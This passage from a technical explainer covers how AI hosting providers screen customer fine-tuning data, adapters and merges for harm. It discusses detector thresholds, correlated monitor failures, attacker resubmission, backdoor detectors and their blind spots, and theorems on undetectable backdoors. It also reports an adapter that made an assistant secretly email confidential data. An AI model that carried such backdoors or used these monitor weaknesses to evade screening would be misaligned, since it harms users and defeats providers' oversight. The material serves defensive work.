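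Lowering the threshold here would add too much review work for the few extra harmful jobs it would catch. At a 5% false positive rate, the same agent's detection rate was 60.1%. The provider would catch 0.8 more harmful jobs a month on average, but it would also flag about 400 more harmless ones, which would take another 300 hours to review. A single reviewer with 120 hours a month can handle 160 flags, but about 511 would arrive. By the end of the first month, 351 jobs would be waiting for review, and a customer whose job was newly flagged would wait more than two months.

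A provider can use the same comparison to set any threshold. It should estimate how many more harmful modifications a looser setting would catch, how many more harmless ones it would flag, and what else the reviewers could do with the time they would spend on the extra flags. In this example, 300 hours would be better spent improving the tests.

These figures depend on the number of harmful jobs, which the provider doesn't know. With 2 harmful jobs a month instead of 20, about one in 90 flagged jobs would be harmful, and with 200, slightly more than half would be. Checking a random sample of accepted jobs is a slow way to estimate the number, because only about 9 of the 9,889 accepted jobs in the example are harmful. A reviewer who checked 100 a month would find one about every 11 months, even without missing any. A provider can measure its detection rate much faster by secretly adding harmful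 jobs of its own to the queue, as long as it keeps the resulting models away from customers.

### Checks that miss the same cases

Adding a second check with the same 56.2% detection rate looks like a big improvement. Each check misses 43.8% of harmful jobs, and if the misses were independent, both would miss only 0.438², or 19%. The provider would then miss about 4 of the 20 harmful jobs instead of 9. But jobs that fool one check often fool the other. If the miss rates are m₁ and m₂, and φ is the correlation between the misses, then

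P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + φ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)).

With φ = 0.39, the chance that both checks miss a harmful job is 29%, so the provider misses about 6 harmful jobs. With φ = 1, the second check catches nothing new. If a flag from either check sends a job to review, the second check could nearly double the number of false alarms.

The 0.39 comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, who asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. This was the average correlation between two models' errors. By a standard formula for correlated samples, k judges are worth

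k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent ones, which comes to 2.2 for this panel. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli's panel included models as old as GPT-4o, but better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among accurate models, as well as among models that share a developer or an architecture.

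Checks that use different evidence are less likely to fail together. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) tested this on a different problem, whether an AI agent should be allowed to pay an invoice. Twelve small models from four families each checked the payment against one of three independent records. When forged evidence reliably fooled a model into approving a fraud, it fooled only models that read the same record. A rule requiring approvals based on at least two different records was as safe as the best rule that simply counted votes, but it blocked 0.9% of correct payments instead of 7.4%. Three of the strongest commercial models of 2026 showed the same pattern of failures.

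For fine-tuning data, the content filter, the file summary and an agent that only reads the file all use the same evidence, so a harmful file that looks innocent can get past all three. A safety evaluation instead uses the model's answers, and a probe uses its activations. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of a probe and a separate classifier were more independent than those of two classifiers, even though all of them were trained on much the same data. Combining the probe with a small classifier also worked better than combining two classifiers, and used less compute.

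The comparison with payments has limits, because a customer who writes the training file also influences the answers and the activations. Zanolini's records were supposed to be independent, but one attack still left only one record's readers approving a correct payment, which the two-record rule would then have blocked. Adding an ordinary program that compared the fields fixed this, because wording can't influence its result. The same is true of the fixed rules in the table.

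Before adding another check, a provider should run it on the harmful modifications that existing checks missed. The new check's overall detection rate is a poor guide to how many of those it would catch. For example, the attack that hid a trait in unrelated data got past the standard checks, and Egler and colleagues' agent also caught it less often than any other attack.

### Repeated submission

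The 82% chance given earlier, that at least one of three submissions of a harmful job passes, assumes that the audits are independent:

1 − 0.562³ = 82%.

A harmful customer has a 44% chance of getting a model through with one attempt and a 94% chance with five. If all 20 harmful customers in the example tried three times, about 16 would get a model through, compared with 9 if each tried once.

Resubmitting an unchanged file helps an attacker most when the result of each check is independent of the others. If the agent always caught some kinds of attack and never caught others, resubmitting would make no difference, and the chance of getting through would stay at 44%. The real figure is probably somewhere in between. Reusing the first verdict for close copies removes most of the advantage of resubmitting, but a customer can also learn from each refusal and send something different.

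That makes it important to limit attempts. A limit on refusals is fairer than a limit on submissions. After two refusals in a month, for example, a human reviewer could check every further job from that customer. If false alarms were independent and affected 1% of jobs, an honest business with 20 jobs a month would reach that limit in fewer than 2% of months. But false alarms cluster by subject, so a security company or a clinic would reach it more often. Reviewers should therefore be able to exempt customers they have already cleared.

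The limit has to cover linked accounts, since three accounts with one attempt each are as useful to an attacker as one account with three. Payment details, verified identities and similar files can reveal a link, but none is conclusive. Two employees of one company might well share a payment card and a data set, so a link should lead to review rather than automatic refusal.

Detailed refusal messages help dishonest customers as well as honest ones, especially if they include an exact score, which shows whether a small change helped. But about nine in ten flagged customers in the example did nothing wrong, and they have lost time and perhaps a product launch. It seems unfair to withhold the reason from them in order to hinder the others.

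A provider can explain its decision without revealing how its detector works. It should tell the customer which stage the job failed, which rule or category was involved, whether a person has looked at it, and how to appeal, but it can keep the score, the threshold and the exact test prompts private. On appeal, a reviewer can discuss particular examples with a verified customer. If the changes accidentally made the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, the provider can be more open from the start, because the advice that helps, such as adding examples of refusals to the training data, makes the model safer whoever follows it.

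### Modifications that run together

As noted earlier, adapters that are safe separately may not be safe together. When two of them change the same matrix, the result is

W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂.

The weight changes add together, but their effects on the model's behaviour may not, because each layer works on activations that earlier layers have already changed.

In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) added four public adapters to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at full strength. Each adapter had passed an audit that checked only that it was made for that base model and was large enough to have an effect. The model's score fell from 62.8% to 44.5% on a coding test and from 70.7% to 60.3% on school mathematics. At half strength, the mathematics score recovered almost completely, to 70.5%, but the coding score reached only 56.1%. A provider therefore has to approve the adapters' strengths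 as well as the combination.

Safety behaviour can disappear in the same way. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a one-billion-parameter model to grade how harmful medical requests were, and another to refuse harmful requests. The first copy graded 77% of requests correctly. Merging the two copies by any of four standard methods cut that accuracy to 12.9% or less, while the refusal rate for adversarial requests stayed between 81% and 85%. This happened even though the two changes to the weights were almost perpendicular (cosine similarity 0.011), so a provider can't assume that perpendicular changes are compatible. The grading ability was probably lost partly because the refusal training changed the weights four to five times as much as the grading training did.

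Neither experiment involved anyone trying to cause harm. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) reports a deliberate attack in which models that had each appeared safe gave harmful responses up to 85.4% of the time after merging. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that merging adapters can invalidate the assumptions behind their separate evaluations.

The simplest policy is to treat each combination as a new modification, with its own safety evaluation and approval record. Ten approved adapters can form 1,013 different combinations of two or more, so the provider should test only those that customers ask for and block the rest. A steering vector used with an adapter also counts as a combination, because the adapter changes the activations to which the software adds the vector. The provider should also keep the adapters as separate files. *Compress then Merge* (2026)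 notes that merging makes it harder to trace behaviour back to whoever supplied an adapter, which would slow any later investigation.

### Screening again after a change

An approval also applies only to the base model on which the provider ran its tests. Aharon and colleagues randomly sampled 80 public adapters, and 66% of those they could load did not match their declared base model. One adapter offered for Llama 3.1 had been made for Llama 3. It loaded normally, but adding it to a merge increased the loss on the mathematics test from 9.2 to 21.7 percentage points. A provider that updates a base model should therefore expect old adapters to load but work incorrectly.

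When the base model changes, the provider has to repeat the safety evaluation for every adapter and vector it wants to keep. Testing 5,000 modifications with 330 prompts each produces 1.65 million answers. The provider can start with the most heavily used modifications and keep the old base model running until it finishes. It also has to recalibrate weight detectors and refusal directions. It doesn't need to rescreen fine-tuning data if the content filter hasn't changed, but it has to train a new model on that data and test the result.

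New tests can reveal faults in models that customers already rely on. The provider should run a new test first on models in use, which it can do only if it has kept their weights. A serious failure, such as a working backdoor, justifies withdrawing the model immediately. For a small increase in harmful answers, a deadline for repairs is more reasonable. Each round of screening also produces false alarms. At a 1% false positive rate, screening 5,000 harmless models would flag about 50, so the provider should plan reviewers' time before each round.

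### Classifiers and account limits

After release, the provider can check what users ask and what the model answers. A text classifier is useful here because a customer's modification can't change it. But checking questions and answers separately is risky, for the same reason as with training examples. Cunningham and colleagues replaced separate input and output classifiers with one that reads each answer together with the conversation before it. Testers Anthropic had recruited to break the safeguards found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the old system, and 2 in 226,000 on the new one.

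The new classifier needed 50% more computing power, so Anthropic added a probe that needs little. The final system used about 3.5% as much computing power as the one with separate classifiers, and the testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. The difference between one serious weakness and two is too small to show that the final system is more robust than the version before it, but the saving in computing power is clear. *Exstill* reports Anthropic's estimate that the overhead is about 1% of the computing power used to serve the model. In a month-long trial on real traffic in December 2025, the system would have refused 0.05% of requests.

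These results cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so a provider would need other classifiers for fraud or self-harm. The provider must also check that a probe trained on the base model still works on a customer's version, whose activations may differ. It can do this with little extra work by recording the probe's scores during the safety evaluation, when the changed model is already answering harmful requests.

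Checks can also delay answers. According to *Exstill*, OpenAI uses small classifiers to choose what its slower reasoning model should assess, and sometimes runs that model in parallel with the conversation to avoid delays. When it runs in parallel, a user could read a harmful answer before the check finishes. OpenAI's guide to its safety checks describes a compromise in which the company may hold back answers to suspicious users until extra checks are complete, while everyone else gets answers at the usual speed.

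Checks on single requests become more useful when the provider combines the results for each account. OpenAI warns an organisation that repeatedly makes high-risk requests to GPT-5, and cuts off its access if the requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days. Businesses can also attach a "safety identifier" to each request, so that OpenAI can block one end user instead of the whole organisation. OpenAI says it currently can't unblock an identifier, which makes a mistaken block serious for that user. It also tells businesses to stop blocked users from opening new accounts.

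The identifier should be a hash of the user's email address or internal ID, so that OpenAI doesn't receive the address. This protects privacy only partly, because the hash still links a person's requests, and anyone who knows how the business computed it could test likely addresses against it. A dishonest business could also send a new identifier with every request, so the provider still needs totals for the whole account.

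Those totals should be measured as a share of each customer's traffic. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of requests, a customer with 100,000 requests a day gets 50 false flags a day, while one with 100 requests a day gets one about every 20 days. A fixed limit of five flags a day would cut off the larger customer on false flags alone. Totals work well for detecting heavy misuse of a model, but a backdoor that someone triggers twice a year will barely change them.

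### Detectors for hidden triggers

Two newer methods look for a backdoor when someone uses it. They need access to the model's internal activations, which a provider has but its customers normally don't.

Obidov, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LoRAScan*, describe a detector that watches the short list of numbers Ah that an adapter's first matrix produces for each word-piece. A trigger tends to produce a spike at one or two word-pieces. If M is the largest size of this list in a prompt and ā is the average, the detector computes

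s = M log(1 + M/ā).

Suppose a prompt has five word-pieces with sizes 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6. The average is 2 and the score s is 6 × ln 4, or about 8.3. If all five had size 6, s would be 6 × ln 2, or about 4.2, because no word-piece would stand out from the rest. Before release, the provider runs 40 ordinary prompts and selects the 5% of adapted matrices where s varies least. Once the model is in use, the provider standardises the scores from those matrices, averages them, and rejects the prompt if the result is far above normal.

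Obidov and colleagues tested a detector on 75 backdoored adapters for five models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. It rejected 98.49% of 12,475 prompts that contained a trigger, compared with 72.1% for a method that looks for odd words in the text. The detector took about 12 seconds to set up for each adapter and added about 30 milliseconds per prompt.

The detector also rejected 3.4% of harmless prompts. The researchers had chosen a threshold that should reject about 0.1% if the scores followed a bell curve, so 40 general prompts were evidently too few to establish what is normal. If one prompt in 10,000 contained a trigger, the detector would reject about 98 prompts with triggers and 34,000 without in every million. Nobody could review that many, and refusing them would annoy many users. A provider that keeps the adapter separate could instead answer rejected prompts with the base model.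 An honest user would get a less tailored answer, and the backdoor would have no effect.

The detector does little to prevent other harms. Two of the models complied with 24.7% and 12.1% of harmful requests without a trigger, and the detector hardly changed those rates. Its readings also depend on how the adapter's maker divided the product BA into B and A, so a provider should convert every adapter to a standard form and then measure the error rates again. The tests did not include an attacker who knew about the detector.

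Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use the difference between the changed weights and the original ones, which also works when the customer supplies complete weights or the provider did the training. They take the 20 strongest output directions from each of two matrices per layer, giving 1,280 directions for a 32-layer model. While ordinary users talk to the model, the software records the highest and lowest cosine similarity between the activations and each direction. It flags any request whose similarity to a direction falls outside the recorded range.

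In eight of nine backdoor set-ups, the method flagged between 93% and 100% of the conversations that contained a trigger, with false positive rates below 1%. In the ninth, it flagged 67%. The researchers think this was because some of that backdoor's trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were also common in the ordinary conversations. On three models trained to forget certain subjects, the method flagged between 36% and 95% of conversations about those subjects.

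This dependence on ordinary traffic is the main weakness. If someone uses the trigger while the software is still learning the normal range, the backdoor becomes part of that range. This can also happen later, because the software widens the range after every flag, so the provider has to act on the first one. The software also needs plenty of traffic. After n normal requests with t directions, the false positive rate is at most about 2t/n, so guaranteeing a rate below 1% with 1,280 directions would take 256,000 requests. Fewer may be enough in practice, but a small customer might never send that many, and public conversations used as a substitute may not resemble that customer's traffic.

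Neither method has to store anyone's words to produce a score. The weight-based method needs to keep only two numbers for each direction. But to investigate a flag, someone usually has to read the conversation. Customers who handle medical or legal matters should know before they sign up when that can happen, who may read the conversation and how long the provider keeps it.

### Network limits and withdrawal

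Limiting what a model can reach may prevent harm that detectors miss. Red Hat, which sells software for running AI models, published a demonstration in September 2026 in which an adapter made a research assistant secretly email confidential data to an outsider while still answering normally. The company recommends storing approved adapters in a private registry, identifying each by its hash, loading them only when the server starts, and restricting which programs can contact the server.

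These measures stop an intruder from loading an unapproved adapter, but they would not stop an approved one from sending the email. The provider therefore also needs to limit outgoing connections, for example by letting the assistant write only to addresses within the customer's company. Any such limit will block some legitimate messages. Loading adapters only at startup is impractical for a host with thousands of customers, because every new adapter would require a restart. Such a host could let its own software load adapters at any time, if the software first checks each file's hash against the approval record.

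If monitoring reveals a harmful modification, the provider should be able to remove it within minutes. The provider can easily switch off a separate adapter or steering vector while the base model keeps running. If the customer supplied complete weights, the provider has to shut down that deployment. Falling back to the base model keeps the customer's service online but may break software that relies on a particular output format, so the provider and customer should agree in advance what will happen.

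The provider should keep a restricted copy of the withdrawn files and the approval record to find out which checks failed. It should then look at the customer's other modifications, at linked accounts, and at anyone else who deployed the same adapter from a shared catalogue. It can't recall copies already downloaded. It can recognise them if someone uploads them again, but a hash alone won't be enough, because changing a single byte changes the hash. Comparing the uploaded adapter's product BA with those of withdrawn adapters would also catch copies with small changes.

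## What a provider can promise

After screening a modification, a provider has to decide what it can truthfully tell customers, regulators and the public. The table lists six promises it might make, roughly from easiest to hardest to keep.

| Promise | Evidence it needs | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| We ran these checks | Dated logs, with the version of each check | The checks missed something |
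| This model came from this screened data | A verifiable link between the data, the base model and the result | The screening missed harm in the data |
| Only these parts of the model could change | A comparison of the weights before and after | Changing those parts was enough to cause harm |
| The failure rate on this kind of request is below this bound | A test on independent requests, and the judge's error rate | Users send other kinds of request |
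| We will stop a harmful model within this time | Records of rehearsals and real withdrawals | Nobody notices the harm |
| The model has no harmful behaviour | A proof that covers every possible input | No provider can get this evidence |

### Promises about the process

A promise to run certain checks is worth little without details, because "a safety evaluation" could mean ten prompts or ten thousand. A useful promise specifies each check, its threshold and its measured error rates.

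A provider can easily verify that only certain parts of a model changed, because hashes of all the other weights should be the same before and after training. It might freeze the layers most involved in refusing harmful requests. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, did this in six models, but the models refused almost nothing after training on 100 harmful examples. The freeze did reduce the share of harmful answers, in one model from about 90% to between 23% and 63%. It worked much better when only a small share of the training data was harmful, as might happen by accident. A Llama model with frozen layers still refused 74% to 92% of harmful requests when 5% of the data was harmful, but only 8% to 14% when 15% was.

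### Failure rates and response times

A promise about the model's failure rate is more informative for customers because it describes what the model does. The provider can estimate the rate from a safety evaluation. If none of the n answers tested fails, 3/n is an approximate 95% upper bound on the rate. The provider has to specify the requests, judge and settings used in the evaluation.

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested four sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3 with its written reasoning on and off. With the same weights, turning reasoning on raised the share of unsafe final answers at every size, from 31.7% to 40.8% in the 1.7-billion-parameter version. But Kaplan's fine-tuned Qwen model, described earlier, was safer with reasoning on. A provider therefore can't assume that a bound measured in one mode holds in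 the other, or guess which mode is less safe. Latif and colleagues also judged the reasoning separately from the answer, because a model can work through a harmful request in text the user can see and then refuse it. A provider's promise should state whether it covers the reasoning, the answer or both.

A provider that makes this promise for many models will sometimes be wrong. With a 95% bound, up to 5% of the models whose true failure rate is above the bound will pass by luck. If 200 of a year's 10,000 models had failure rates above the bound, the provider would make a false promise for up to about ten of them.

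A promised response time should be measured from when the provider confirms a problem, because the provider controls what happens after that and can rehearse it. If 60 rehearsed withdrawals all finish within 30 minutes, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that fewer than 5% would take longer. A promise to catch harmful output within an hour is much harder to support, because the provider would need a detection rate for kinds of harm it has never seen.

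### Why nobody can promise a harmless model

Testing cannot support a promise that a modified model will never give a harmful answer. A vocabulary of 100,000 word-pieces allows 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts of 100 word-pieces, and no test can cover more than a tiny fraction of them. A mathematical proof could cover them all, but it would need an exact definition of harm, which is hard to write because the same explanation of how a lock works is useful to a locksmith and to a burglar. The promise would usually be false of the base model too, since even models with safety training tend to answer a few harmful requests.

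Cryptographers have shown that, for some models, no practical test could confirm even the limited claim that the model has no backdoor.

### The theorem on undetectable backdoors

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagined a bank that pays another company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key. With it, the company can take any application x and find a slightly different one, x′, that gets the opposite decision from the backdoored classifier h̃:

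h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell h̃ from an honestly trained classifier noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

One of the theorem's two main parts covers a detector that can only send inputs and read the answers. In this case, such a backdoor exists for every procedure that trains a classifier, provided that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on them. No efficient test could find even one input on which the backdoored classifier and the original disagree.

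In the other part, the detector also has the weights and the training data. This part covers random Fourier feature models, which have the form

h(x) = sign(Σ w_i cos(2π(g_i · x + b_i))).

Training picks the numbers g_i and b_i at random and learns only the weights w_i. The dishonest company follows the same procedure but tampers with the random numbers. Detecting the tampering would require solving lattice problems, which are hard enough that cryptographers use them to build encryption meant to resist quantum computers. A similar result holds for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative. Its proof assumes that it is hard to solve sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern in a few coordinates of random-looking data.

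If its assumptions hold, the theorem rules out an efficient method that finds every backdoor in every model. It does not show that even one LoRA adapter can hide a backdoor. Its result for detectors that can see the weights covers networks with one hidden layer, whereas a large language model has dozens of layers, and training adjusts nearly all of its weights. Its result for every training procedure assumes the detector can't see the weights, but a provider can. That result also assumes the attacker can redesign the network, while an adapter can only add low-rank changes to matrices the provider permits.

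*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the result to larger networks and to language models, even when the detector has the weights. The extension covers only networks that have been obfuscated, which hides how a program works without changing what it computes. It also assumes that a very strong form of obfuscation exists. A provider that accepts only plain pairs of matrices for a known base model can refuse obfuscated networks.

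### Replies to the theorem

How much the theorem matters to a provider depends partly on how the customer supplies the modification. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considered attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. Suppose an attacker uses 500 examples, each labelled as a trigger or not, to teach the model a rule for recognising triggers. A defender with 500 labelled examples of the same kind could run the same training and learn the rule about as well. The attacker therefore couldn't plant a rule that would be too hard for the defender to learn. In Kaneko's tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the defender could reconstruct every backdoor that worked for the attacker.

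This result is most useful after an incident, because before release a provider usually has no examples of the trigger. If it later finds several hundred in its logs, it could learn the whole rule and block even triggers it hasn't seen. The result doesn't help a provider discover that a backdoor exists. It also doesn't cover attackers who write the weights directly or choose the random numbers used in training. A provider can prevent both by training on customers' data with its own code and random numbers, but a host that accepts finished adapters can't.

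Another reply is to remove backdoors without looking for them. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, illustrate the idea with a program that adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u and has the program compute

(x + u) + (y − u).

The program does three calculations, all on random-looking numbers, so an attacker can't arrange for one particular sum to fail. All three are correct 61% of the time (0.85³). If the user repeats this 101 times with new values of u and takes the most common answer, that answer will be wrong at most about 1% of the time.

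The researchers proved that related methods remove backdoors when the correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or a "Fourier-heavy" function, a class that includes shallow decision trees. The methods don't need the model's weights, but they rely on turning one question into several random ones whose answers combine to give the original answer. There is no obvious way to do that with a request for legal advice. The researchers call their evidence preliminary, and it doesn't yet support a promise about a language model.

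### Limiting the size of a change

A provider that can't find every backdoor might instead limit how far a modification can move the model. For a single matrix,

‖ΔWx‖ ≤ ‖ΔW‖ ‖x‖,

where ‖ΔW‖ is the largest singular value of the change. This bound is attractive because it holds for every input x, including triggers that nobody has thought of.

The bound becomes very weak in a deep network. Take a simplified network made only of 30 matrices, one after another, each with a largest singular value of 1. Suppose a modification changes each matrix by at most 0.05 on the same measure. The output can then move by up to

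(1.05³⁰ − 1) ‖x‖ = 3.32 ‖x‖,

or 332% of the input's length. The original output is at most as long as the input, so a movement of 200% would be enough to reverse it completely. To keep the total below 5%, the provider would have to limit the change in each layer to about 0.16%, which might leave the customer with a model that has hardly learned anything.

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) proposes adding the bounds for each layer instead of multiplying them. In the example, this would give 150% instead of 332%, which is still too large to be useful. The sum is also valid only if each layer's bound already accounts for how later layers can amplify its change.

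The direction of a change matters far more than its size. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, a change with a total length of about 840 across 7 billion weights. They concluded, with 99% confidence, that such noise leaves the model's safety score unchanged in more than 90% of directions. Yet ten steps of training on harmful examples made the model's safety collapse.

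Chen and colleagues also derived a bound that covers every direction. It applies to a smoothed model, meaning one to which the provider adds random noise with standard deviation σ whenever it runs. If the smoothed model has an average safety score of p before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning moves the weights by a total distance D, the score afterwards is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z. For Qwen2.5-7B, they established a score of at least 0.9 at σ = 0.003. To guarantee that the score stays above 0.5, D must be less than 0.003 × 1.28, or about 0.0038. This is roughly 200,000 times smaller than the random change that did no harm.

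A total of 0.0038 spread over 7 billion weights allows an average change of about 0.00000005 per weight. Storing a weight of 0.02 in a common two-byte format can introduce a rounding error more than a hundred times as large. Chen and colleagues call their guarantee loose, and a useful fine-tuning job is unlikely to stay within it. The guarantee also covers only the average score on one set of harmful requests.

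### Certified fine-tuning

Some newer methods certify a particular score instead of limiting the overall size of the change. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) starts with a model that performs well on some task and calculates a range for each weight, such that any combination of weights within these ranges keeps the score above a stated level. The customer can then train on any data, by any method. If a weight ends up outside its range, the provider moves it back to the nearest permitted value.

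To certify the ranges, the method works out the highest and lowest output that each layer could produce, given everything the previous layer could produce. This takes at most about four times as much computing as running the model normally. It also needs an allowance for having tested only a sample of inputs. With N inputs, a failure score between 0 and 1, and 95% confidence, the allowance is

√(ln 20 / 2N).

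For 3,000 inputs this margin is 2.2 percentage points, so the provider would need a worst-case rate of at most 2.8% on the sample to certify a failure rate below 5%.

The output ranges become looser with every layer, so in a deep network the method can end up allowing almost no change to the early layers. In their tests on large models, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore changed only one final layer, which sorted texts using fixed lists of numbers from the larger model. They first trained this layer to recognise hate speech in one data set, then updated it for others while guaranteeing a minimum accuracy on the first.

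This is a small part of what customers want, but a provider could sell it now. Ayala, whose file of violent examples Microsoft rejected, needed only a classifier. A customer like that could train a final layer, leaving the larger model unchanged, and get a certificate for the layer's accuracy on a stated kind of text.

No comparable certificate exists in this research for a model that writes text freely. *CSULoRA* (2026) gives a formula for correcting a trained adapter, using the difference between a model before and after safety training. The correction substantially reduced the success of attacks in tests, but it doesn't formally guarantee safe behaviour. Li and colleagues found that defences designed for one stage of fine-tuning rarely worked against attacks at another, so good results against one attack only weakly support a general promise.

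### Signatures and proofs of training

A provider can get much stronger evidence of where a model came from. A digital signature on a file shows that the holder of a particular key approved it and that nobody has altered it since. Signing takes very little computation, because hashing a 34-megabyte adapter takes a fraction of a second. A signed record could list the hashes of the base model, the training data, the training code and the finished weights. Aharon and colleagues found adapters that did not match their declared base model, and such a record would help with those. But the signer could still be mistaken or lying about how the training went.

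A cryptographic proof can remove the need to trust the signer. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party shows that it did a calculation correctly without revealing private inputs such as the weights. These proofs still require too much computation to be practical for large models. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that adds up to 15 minutes to the time a model with 13 billion parameters takes to produce a single word-piece. At 15 minutes each, an answer of 500 word-pieces would take more than five days. Researchers have used such proofs for LoRA training, which changes far fewer weights than full training, but the computation required has kept them from going further.

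Jin and colleagues propose spot checks as an alternative with less overhead. Their system, AFTUNE, divides a training run into blocks, each covering a few layers over a few steps. The provider saves the numbers that pass between blocks and sends hashes of them to the customer. Later, the customer chooses some blocks at random for a trusted execution environment to recalculate. This environment is a protected part of a processor that even the machine's owner can't tamper with. They report that the overhead is modest.

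Spot checks are good at finding widespread cheating. If 1% of the blocks are false, checking 300 at random will find at least one false block 95% of the time. But a dishonest trainer might alter one block out of 10,000 and calculate all the others honestly from the altered result. 300 checks would then find the false block only 3% of the time.

AFTUNE lets a customer check on a provider. Uploaded adapters would need the reverse, with the adapter's maker producing the evidence and the host checking it. The host could then screen the training data file and would have good reason to believe that the adapter came from that file. The evidence would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, because the dishonest company in the 2022 theorem tampered only with those. The host could supply these numbers itself.

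Even a perfect proof of training shows only where a model came from. A customer could prove that an adapter was trained on the ten everyday question-and-answer pairs in Li and colleagues' experiment, and the model would still comply with most harmful requests. The proof is useful because it identifies the data for the provider to audit.

### What providers say now

In their public documents, the large providers promise little more than to run checks. Microsoft describes its checks as steps to "help detect and prevent" harmful content, and says it tests fine-tuned models with the same approach it uses for its base models. OpenAI leaves customers to check that the model suits their use. In these documents, neither company states a failure rate, a confidence level or a time limit for withdrawing a harmful model. Microsoft promises no safety evaluation for weights that customers import.

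This caution is reasonable, but customers need more information to decide what testing to do themselves. Both companies could publish the number of test prompts and the error rates of their judges without revealing the prompts. These documents are also technical guides, not contracts. A contract can settle who pays if something goes wrong, but it doesn't make a model safer, and it can't cancel duties the law places on the parties.

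### Responsibility under the EU AI Act

In the EU AI Act, "provider" means the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A host that runs someone else's open-weight model is generally not its provider under the Act. Below, "developer" means the company with these legal duties.

Under the EU AI Act, a customer who modifies a general-purpose model can become the developer of a new one. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission set an indicative threshold of more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. If the customer can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models the Act classes as posing systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for others. A customer whose modification exceeds the threshold takes on a developer's duties for the modification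 only, such as documenting the new training data.

Almost no customer of a fine-tuning service will reach the threshold. Suppose a developer trained a model on 15 trillion word-pieces, and a customer fine-tunes it on 5,000 examples of 500 word-pieces each, three times over. The customer's training covers 7.5 million word-pieces, so it uses about one two-millionth of the original computing power, which is less than 1/600,000 of the threshold. A steering vector takes even less computing power.

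The threshold measures effort, which predicts danger poorly. For example, the ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo described earlier would not have made the customer a developer. The original developer keeps its duties for the original model. If that model poses systemic risk, those duties include assessing and reducing the risk, and a developer that sells fine-tuning can hardly leave fine-tuning out of the assessment.

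Other duties depend on what the customer uses the model for. Once the rules on high-risk systems apply, a customer who adapts a general-purpose system to judge whether people are creditworthy can become legally responsible for a high-risk system, no matter how little training the change took. A provider should therefore ask customers how they intend to use the model. It should also check whether the Commission has revised its guidelines before relying on the one-third threshold.

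### Accepting fewer kinds of modification

A provider can make stronger promises if it accepts fewer kinds of modification. If it does the training itself on a customer's data, it can sign a record linking the data, settings, random numbers and finished weights, which it can't do for an adapter from an unknown maker. It can also concentrate its testing on a few base models and calibrate each detector properly. If it offers a menu of steering vectors it has tested, it can publish their measured failure rates before any customer chooses one.

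However, some customers have good reasons to want the other routes. A hospital may be unable to send patient records to a provider but could train an adapter on its own machines. Customers who can bring their own adapters can also change providers more easily. Turning customers away doesn't necessarily prevent harm, because many can run a modified open-weight model themselves, with nobody screening the modification or monitoring its use. If every provider closed fine-tuning, as OpenAI is doing, outside researchers would also have fewer real services to test these checks on.

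The best compromise is probably to keep all three routes, with different conditions for each. Fine-tuning on submitted data could be the standard service. A provider could accept outside adapters from verified customers who supply signed records, and limit what models that use them can do, such as by withholding tools that send messages or money. An adapter with no record of its origin could run only for the customer who uploaded it, with closer monitoring. Customers could choose steering vectors from the menu, or use custom ones after a full test. The provider should describe each route separately, so that customers don't take evidence for one as evidence for another.

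### A statement a provider could defend

The following example statement is for a model that the provider fine-tuned itself. Its numbers are invented, but the bound is calculated from them. If the judge finds 12 harmful answers in 3,000, the 95% upper bound on the harmful-answer rate is about 0.65%. Because the judge detects only 90% of harmful answers, we divide by 0.9, which raises the bound to about 0.72%. The statement rounds this up.

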